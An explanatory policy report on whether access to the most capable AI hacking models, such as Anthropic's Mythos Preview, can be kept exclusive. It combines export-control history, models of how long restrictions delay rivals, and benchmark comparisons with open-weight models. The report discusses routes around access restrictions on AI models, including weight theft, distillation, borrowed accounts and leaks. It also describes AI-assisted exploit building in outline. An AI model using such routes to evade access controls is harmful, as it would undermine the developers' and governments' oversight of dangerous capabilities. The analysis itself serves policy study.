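# Can access to the most capable AI models be kept exclusive? Evidence from AI releases and from past controls on dual-use technology

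## What restricting access to an AI model means

Access to an AI model is restricted when a developer or a government chooses who may use it. On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to offer it to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted better safeguards before releasing such a model to the public, and it expected others to have similar models before long. A version with safeguards went on general sale in June, as Axios reported in *Anthropic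 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Whether restricted access can keep an ability exclusive, and for how long, depends first on what the chosen users receive.

### Weights, hosting and the off switch

Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, though it can still do everything it could before.

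AI models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, put the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the weights are computer files, so they are cheap to copy, and anyone who has the files and enough computers can run the model without asking permission.

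Most customers of the leading companies never hold a model's weights. They have hosted access, which means they send a request over the internet, the provider's computers run the model, and an answer comes back. Bengio and colleagues use "hosted access" only for use through an app and count access through a programming interface separately. This report groups the two because customers don't receive the weights in either case, which is what matters for exclusivity. The launch partners for Mythos Preview had only hosted access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, they could reach the model through the company's own interface or through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them.

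A provider can switch off a hosted model for every customer and later restore it for selected ones, as events in June 2026 showed. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026).

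A developer cannot reliably withdraw access to an open-weight model after releasing it. Sites that distribute models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still find a copy that somebody else has stored. The developer also can no longer see what users do with the model, and users can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts all these points. Its agreement carries some weight because one of its co-authors is the Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases open models itself. The paper calls open release one-directional because a company can publish a closed model later but can never close a published one. It adds that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill,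 so publication helps well-resourced groups first.

Hosting a model keeps its weights private unless someone steals them, but competitors can still use its answers to train their own models. This practice, called distillation, lets a "student" model pick up some of the abilities of its "teacher" without access to the teacher's weights. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously. According to Axios, the public Fable 5 redirects certain requests related to distillation to a weaker model, as it does with risky questions about hacking or biology.

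The June order was an export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign persons. Governments have long used such controls on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses; encryption software was once a prominent case. According to Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, official lists name the items for which an exporter needs a licence, and "catch-all" rules can extend the requirement to unlisted items if the buyer intends them for certain weapons. How these rules apply to AI models is open to interpretation, but two features affect exclusivity regardless. The rules generally exempt software and information already in the public domain, which leaves out most published weights. Exporters also usually send software over a network, where customs officers don't see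 it.

### Why the same finding serves repair and attack

The oldest flaw that Anthropic described in April illustrates dual use in software security. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing pieces. OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, has handled such reports since 1998. Its code checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), if someone supplies a start value about two billion places from the true position, the subtraction that compares the two numbers overflows. The system then treats the value as lying both before and after the same gap in the data, deletes its only record of that gap, tries to attach a new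 record to the deleted one, and crashes.

OpenBSD's maintainers used that knowledge to make a one-line repair. The added line tells the system to ignore any report with an out-of-range start. The programmer Simon Willison found it in the public code and shows it in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. An attacker could use the same knowledge to remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over the network. The repair also reveals the hole, since anyone can compare the old code with the new to see where it was, and every machine whose owner has not installed the update still has it.

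Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, stresses that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. For a while, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues gave Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found the model more capable than earlier frontier models, with the clearest improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps.

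Anthropic had not trained the model to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which they say also made the model better at patching. If they are right, a developer cannot simply leave out the ability to attack. It can restrict who can use the model, or it can use filters to try to separate attackers' requests from defenders', which is hard when both begin by asking where the program is weak.

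### Three aims

People who defend restricted access tend to give several reasons at once. In its April announcement, for example, Anthropic worried that irresponsible actors might get the ability, promised defenders "a durable advantage", and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A policy can achieve one of these aims while failing at another.

The first is denial, which means keeping an ability from criminals and hostile states. It succeeds only while they have no other way to do the same thing. Even strictly enforced limits on who can use a model fail at this once another developer publishes a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same task. Even before then, the limits achieve less than they seem to if attackers can do serious damage with weaker tools. Louise Marie Hurel's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British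 defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that in late 2025 used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Anthropic does not promise permanent denial. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, it said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Success should therefore be measured by how long restrictions delay attackers, and the delay will differ between them. A state with its own AI industry can build a substitute, whereas a criminal gang probably has to wait until one is published or leaks.

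Giving defenders a head start is a more modest aim. Selected defenders can use an ability that attackers do not yet have, on the assumption that attackers will eventually get it too. The head start succeeds if, when attackers catch up, the software people use has fewer exploitable flaws than it would otherwise have had. A few months of exclusivity might be enough for that, but even years would achieve nothing if the repairs never reached users. When Anthropic launched the programme, more than 99% of the flaws that its researchers had found with the model were still unpatched.

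The third aim is a lead over rivals, commercial or national. This aim is met if competitors stay behind and the leader gains something from being ahead, such as revenue, contracts or military advantage. Old abilities can spread without harming the lead, provided the leader keeps producing better ones. Staying ahead is not enough for denial, because a model that finds security flaws is just as useful to an attacker months later, even if better models exist by then.

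Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the commercial motive explains the decision to restrict access. Hurel observes that giving the US government early access can work as a "moat" for an AI company and help it win public contracts. Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, but still thought the caution was justified this time. The partner list gives some support to Willison's judgement because it included Google, which builds competing models. But the partners were also future customers, and Anthropic had already published the price they would pay once $100 million in free credits ran out.

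The aims also conflict in practice. Denial works better with a short list of users, because access can escape from every organisation admitted, while a head start works better with a long one. By June Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations and predicting that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A national lead conflicts with both aims when the defenders are foreigners. The June order cut off allied users along with everyone else, and iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* records the complaint that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage. Hurel argues that countries shut out in this way will turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If that forecast is right, the restriction will have weakened the lead it was meant to protect.

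### Questions that evidence can answer

"Can access be kept exclusive?" is too loose to test. It becomes more tractable as three questions:

1. How long does a lead last before someone else builds a substitute?
2. How well does the boundary around the chosen users hold in the meantime?
3. What do those users do with the time?

Exclusive access ends when a rival builds a substitute or the model leaks, whichever happens first. If rivals need nine months to build a substitute and a thief needs two to steal the model, defenders have two months to repair their systems. Even a good repair comes too late if it takes four months to reach most machines.

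Work on the first question includes theoretical models of delay and measurements of the lag between one model reaching a level of ability and a model from another source matching it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, puts the lag of advanced open-weight models at only several months. Such figures generally come from test scores, and a model can match another on a test without matching it at breaking into a well-defended network. Older technologies provide evidence over longer periods, since historians can date both when a government began to restrict a technology and when foreigners had their own.

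The evidence about the boundary comes from earlier restricted releases and the ways people got around them, including stolen weights, borrowed accounts and distillation. This record is skewed because it contains only the breaches that somebody noticed and made public. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring at best, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed.

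How defenders use the time should be the easiest of the three to observe, and in some ways it is, because companies readily publish how many flaws their models have found. Far fewer figures exist for the later steps of confirming that a flaw is real, writing a patch and installing it on the machines at risk. Anthropic said in June that these steps had become the bottleneck. A fair test would also compare the repairs with what the same defenders would have fixed anyway, using the models that everyone else could buy.

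## What theoretical models of delay predict

Training the best AI model in the world costs more each year, while training one as good as last year's best costs less. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) uses these trends to distinguish two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whichever models are currently the best, so a government pursuing it can concentrate on the few developers who can afford the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the American power grid. More people can reach that level every year. Toner observes that a capability that once required a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

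Denial and the defenders' head start both concern a fixed level of ability, while a lead over rivals depends on who is at the frontier. Toner compares controlling a fixed level of ability to an imaginary version of nuclear arms control in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly expect that controls on a fixed level of AI ability would have to cover ever smaller developers and perhaps one day private citizens, though controls on whoever is ahead may remain feasible. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models using more computing power than was used for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020.

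### How old abilities spread while leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why copying gets cheaper and who gains from it. Cheaper chips lower the price of each computing operation, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. The number of operations per dollar on AI chips roughly doubled every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the number of operations needed about every nine months. Together, those rates make the same result about thirteen times cheaper in two years. Actual prices fell slightly faster. Training a program to label a standard set of pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

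Pilz and colleagues call the falling price of a given result the access effect. Under a second effect, the performance effect, the same budget buys a better model each year, which helps the largest spenders too. If a giant company, a mid-sized one and an individual all keep their budgets constant, the giant is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability. After further efficiency gains the mid-sized company can do it, and eventually so can the individual. By then the giant has newer abilities that neither of the others can afford, so it stays ahead even though each ability eventually spreads.

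In practice, leaders also raise their budgets and keep their best algorithms secret, which widens the gap. Pilz and colleagues put the computing cost of GPT-3 at about $4.6 million and cite a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4, three years later. But if a leader publishes its weights or a thief steals them, everyone else can skip the training cost.

A permanent lead might help defenders, who could use the newest model against attackers using older ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Pilz and colleagues think cybersecurity is a promising case, since defenders with a stronger model could find flaws before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

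The lead itself may shrink if performance has a ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a company that multiplies its training budget by about 3.6 every year with a developer who never spends more than $1,000. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Performance is measured by the model's error in predicting text, which falls more and more slowly as computing power grows. With the paper's main estimate of how fast the error falls, the gap widens for about three years and then shrinks towards nothing, because the company's growing spending brings smaller and smaller gains. With an older estimate, the gap takes about ten years to peak. Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether these results would hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since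 such models can go beyond imitating human text.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and two co-authors, has since qualified the argument. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any score with an upper limit. On a score without one, the gap generally closes only if the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. The choice of score therefore matters. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat any human champion, so more computing power no longer helps a program beat humans, though it may still help it beat other programs.

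Some attacks are like the first case. Fogelson and colleagues give the example that once a model can reliably reproduce a software flaw, further improvement may add little harm. The speed of an attack, the number of targets and the ability to adapt to active defenders have no such obvious limit. An old model may therefore be enough for a criminal to attack a hospital that has not installed its updates, but fail against a bank whose staff use the newest model. Even where the gap must close, the proof doesn't give a date, and the gap can grow for years first.

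Predicting when a rival will catch up requires an account of how that rival makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind and gets about four fifths of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to draw level, because it has less to pick up as the gap closes. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. The scenarios' inputs are not estimates of any real country, but the distinction between lag and catch-up time is sound. A developer who knows that a rival is six months behind still does not know how long the rival would need to match a given model.

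### Whom a restriction delays

Rival developers are only some of the people whom a restriction keeps waiting. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks how long each group waits and what society gains or loses in the meantime. The starting point is a laboratory that already has a dual-use model and must choose one of four policies:

- controlled access, with no public release;
- a defender-first window, a form of staged release in which selected defenders get the model at once and the public gets it at a fixed time, τ;
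- immediate release of the weights with safeguards against misuse;
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

Three groups respond to the laboratory's choice. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they cannot get the model. Opportunistic adversaries mostly don't look for one, but their numbers grow when a capable model is easy to get. Defenders work in many organisations, and the laboratory has not selected most of these for access, so they may have to look for substitutes too.

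Commey treats the time needed to find a substitute as random, because nobody knows in advance when a search will succeed. Sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year give average waits of about 12.5 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders. Because the rates are constant, someone who has searched for a year is no more likely to succeed next week than someone who started today.

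An adversary can pursue several routes to a model's capabilities at once, including theft, distillation, an intermediary's account and a rival's published weights, and the wait ends when any one of them succeeds. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a short period is very nearly the sum of their separate chances, so their rates add. In an invented example, theft alone would take 24 months on average, distillation 12 and a rival's release 8. The monthly rates are then 1/24, 2/24 and 3/24, which add up to 6/24. The average wait is therefore 4 months, half as long as the fastest route would take alone. Perfect security against theft would lengthen it only to 4.8 months. This is discouraging for a developer, because guarding its own computers does not stop its rivals from publishing their weights.

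Commey then compares how much time each group spends with the ability under controlled access. A discount rate ρ gives earlier months more weight than later ones. As a fraction of having the model permanently from the first day, the value of access to a group with rate λ is

λ / (λ + ρ)

The fraction of the value of immediate access that a group gets rises with its λ. A restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access time exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With Commey's illustrative values and a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 73% of the value of immediate access and defenders get 67%. Both would get 100% under open release, so defenders lose slightly more from the restriction.

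This comes close to the complaint of security professionals whom a restriction shuts out, but Commey explicitly rejects the conclusion that the laboratory should publish. The inequality concerns only the time that two groups spend with the model. It leaves out opportunistic adversaries, who would hardly ever find a substitute and so would gain almost the whole ability from publication. It also leaves out the harm of never being able to recall the weights.

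The inequality also leaves out how useful the model is to each side. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year of restriction, 14% of adversaries and 61% of defenders would still lack a substitute. When these shares are multiplied by usefulness, publishing the model then adds 0.68 units of ability to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders, even though the restriction delayed defenders more.

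The argument for publication is stronger when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Restricting access then takes nothing from that state, but it may deprive the state's targets of something useful. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents other actors from causing.

Commey ranks the policies by adding up the discounted benefits of each, then subtracting the harm and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. With the illustrative values, the defender-first window scores slightly higher than safeguarded open weights. Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights ranked first in 44% of them, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%.

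These percentages depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access won 8% of the time with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. The exercise can show which inputs matter. Controlled access won 25% of runs in the slowest quarter of adversary search rates and 13% in the fastest. It won under 3% of runs in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse and 38% in the highest. In these runs, the case for permanent control depended more on amateurs than on the hostile states that debates about restriction tend to focus on.

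### The chance that defenders finish first

A defender-first window protects people only if defenders have repaired their systems before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of this for one representative deployment. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, so that their average time is 1/μ. The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λ_S t). If the two are independent, multiplying them gives the chance that defenders finish just then and are still first. Adding up all the moments from zero to τ gives

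∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ_S)t) dt = μ/(μ+λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the defenders' chance of finishing before the adversaries if there were no public release. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release date. A longer window raises only the second factor, which cannot exceed one.

As an invented example, suppose adversaries need six months on average and the public release comes after six months. If defenders need three months on average, μ is 1/3 per month and λ_S is 1/6 per month, so the first factor is 2/3, the second is 0.95, and the chance is about 63%. If defenders need a year on average, the chance drops to about 26%. The table adds three ways to try to improve the second case.

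| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average time | Public release after | Chance that defenders are first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | 63% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 26% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 32% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 32% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 43% |

Doubling the window adds only six percentage points, and making it endless would add just one more. Doubling the time adversaries need also adds about six points, because the public release still gives them the model after six months. Halving the time defenders need adds 17. If all defenders work at the same rate, these figures are also the average share of them who are protected in time. In that case, defenders who need a year still have about three quarters of their systems exposed when the head start ends. How fast real organisations repair their systems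 is therefore at least as important as how long the developer holds the model back.

Defenders also need a fix to deploy. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) had earlier argued that whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can absorb it and put a fix in place. Commey turned these considerations into the substitution rates and μ. Attackers gain little from publication if they would soon have made the discovery themselves or lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most can apply the knowledge but probably wouldn't have found it themselves.

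Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against adopting the norms of computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours defenders because somebody can fix it. They saw no reason to assume the same of AI research in general. The models at issue in 2026 are an unusual case because the feared misuse is exploiting software flaws, many of which can be fixed. Experience from computer security is therefore more relevant to them than to a model that helps people make pathogens.

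But repairs can also help attackers, which Commey's model leaves out. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model of a contest played in weekly rounds. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for every user to install it. The attacker must find the flaw and build an exploit, but can skip the search by comparing a shipped patch with the old code. Because the attacker's path is shorter, giving both sides a better AI model doesn't help the defender much. Moving both sides from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender first brought the frequency back down to 0.27.

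The best window in that calculation was 24 weeks, but this shouldn't be treated as a forecast or a recommendation. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of how quickly each model helps with each step, so they used estimates from five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert. They also had to choose how heavily to penalize delay, and the best window was half as long when they simulated one flaw instead of two. Their finding that some head start is better than simultaneous release is more robust, since it held in at least 80% of their trials for every pair of models. But the calculation assumes that the attacker can't steal the new AI model or find a substitute, and so waits until the laboratory releases it. The 24 weeks are therefore what a laboratory might choose if it fully controlled the length of the window.

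### How much depends on the assumptions

Commey assumes that adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate, but an adversary who must first train a model has almost no chance of success in the first week and a much better chance later. If adversaries in the worked example take exactly six months, instead of six months on average, the defenders' chances rise from 63% to 86% and from 26% to 39%. Defenders' work also has a minimum duration, and accounting for it can lower their chances. If repairs take exactly a year, for example, a six-month window is too short to protect any defender.

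The rates may also rise over time. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps growing while the leader's model stays the same, so after two years the follower's catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to less than six. Toner's point about falling costs implies that catching up to any fixed ability gets faster. If so, the later months of a long window are worth less than the formula suggests, because adversaries are more likely to find a substitute in each of them than in an earlier month.

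Independence is harder to defend, because a single event can supply everyone at once. Commey notes that the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Adversaries and excluded defenders who found the model good enough could all stop searching on the day the weights came out. If most substitutes arrive like this, λ_S and λ_D will be close together, and the important difference will be who can use the weights. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which a state agency can arrange much more easily than a small hospital can.

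That example also shows the weakness of treating access as all or nothing. Commey counts a substitute as either adequate or not, but acknowledges that a model might replace another for finding flaws and not for carrying out an intrusion. A skilled attacker could use such a model and do the rest by hand, while a novice would have to wait for a better one. The same restriction can therefore delay novices for a long time and experts hardly at all. An average over all adversaries would hide this difference, and the experts may well be the ones the developer most wants to stop.

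Commey's defender-first window also assumes that the selected users do not leak. Relaxing that assumption lets us compare a short list of users with a long one. In the earlier example, defenders who need a year on average have a 26% chance of finishing first. Suppose that admitting many more organisations halves their average time to six months, which alone would raise the chance to 43%, but also gives adversaries a new route, a leak that takes a year on average. The rates of the two routes add, so the adversaries' average wait falls from six months to four, and the defenders' chance is about 37%, still well above 26%. The longer list would leave defenders worse off only if a leak took less than about three and a half months on average.

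## Measurements of how long a leading model stays ahead

Any calculation of delay requires an estimate of how long a rival or an attacker takes to find a substitute. The closest available measurement is the lag between a leading model and a follower. Testers give the follower and a series of leading models the same tasks, find the earliest leading model that did as well as the follower, and count the time between the two release dates. If an open-weight model released in June scores the same as a closed model from February, the lag is four months.

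Testers start with a follower model and look back to when a leading model reached the same level, so they can measure the lag only for levels that a follower has already matched. They can't measure how long the newest model stays ahead until another model matches it. Until then, past lags can at best be used to forecast how long its lead will last.

The lag also depends on whom the developer wants to keep out. A lead over rivals ends when another company has an equally good closed model. The developer can no longer keep those capabilities from the general public once somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. A hostile state might privately have an equally good model before either event, and outsiders cannot tell when, because the state has every reason to keep it secret.

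### How soon a rival matched Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on narrow tasks, in which a model has to break into a small, self-contained system, and on a longer exercise called The Last Ones, in which it attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

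GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level narrow tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, passed 52.4%. Mythos Preview completed the network attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two; no other model had completed it. The differences between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are too small to rank them. AISI had first reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, which is 4.4 points above the later figure and a larger difference than the 2.8 points between the two models.

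On these results, Anthropic's lead lasted at most 16 days. But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5, tested again, completed it in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received this newer version in April.

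Epoch AI also found that several of the tests that first made the two models look equal were too easy, with both scoring close to the maximum. Harder tests separated them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, AISI's American counterpart), reports that Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 41% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on CAISI's collection of hacking puzzles, though. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

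The stronger version therefore probably kept its lead for months. By 23 July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. These results matched Mythos Preview's on this one test after about three and a half months. But one of the four models may have been Anthropic's own Fable 5, so the results don't prove that a rival had caught up. By December, OpenAI was clearly ahead of Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, on at least one test. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's most difficult simulated network, which Mythos 5 could not do.

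Access to a capability can stay restricted even after a rival offers it in a closed model, because the rival can also choose its customers or refuse dangerous requests. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer control who uses the model or refuse dangerous requests.

### Open-weight models on hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight usually require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

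GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In its own tests, CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability equal to that of Opus 4.6, a February model.

Lags were longer on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

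AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was longer than 7 months. The newer comparison covers only two models, so the evidence that the lag is shrinking is fairly weak.

The faster models improve, the larger the difference in ability that a given lag represents. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

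The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so actual costs may differ. At these prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus. Comparisons that give every model the same number of attempts don't account for this advantage, which matters only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds.

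AISI warned that its July estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, were mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included ExploitBench, a test based on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Models earn points for each stage they reach, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 reached the last stage for none of the flaws, while the best models reached it for 20 on average. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, because it got further through the earlier stages.

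On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps and the best American models 28.5. Yet it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before April. Its lag therefore depends on which result counts as a match:

- Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had managed, which implies a lag of just over five months.
- If one complete attack is enough, Kimi K3 achieved it with a model released 100 days after Mythos Preview.
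- On complete browser exploits, it had not caught up, so that lag was still running.

The most informative result depends on the target. An attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed needs only one success. The simulated network suits such an attacker because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the end. On a closely monitored network, some of the nine failures would probably have alerted defenders.

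The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on it at the end of 2025, and closed models had begun to succeed in early 2026. Kimi K3 also made progress on Irregular's hardest tests, which involve open-ended research on real targets, but it produced no verified solution.

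In August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find security flaws. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, in Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and just below them on ExploitBench. Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym too easy to separate the best models, so GLM-5.3's lead there doesn't show that the lag had vanished. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3 as 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's own combined index of hacking tests.

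Despite that lag, GLM-5.3 could still do harm. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the repaired code but had not yet shipped the updates to users.

### An open-weight match for Mythos

AISI's next comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), found that Moonshot's newer model performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither took over the hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none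 of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

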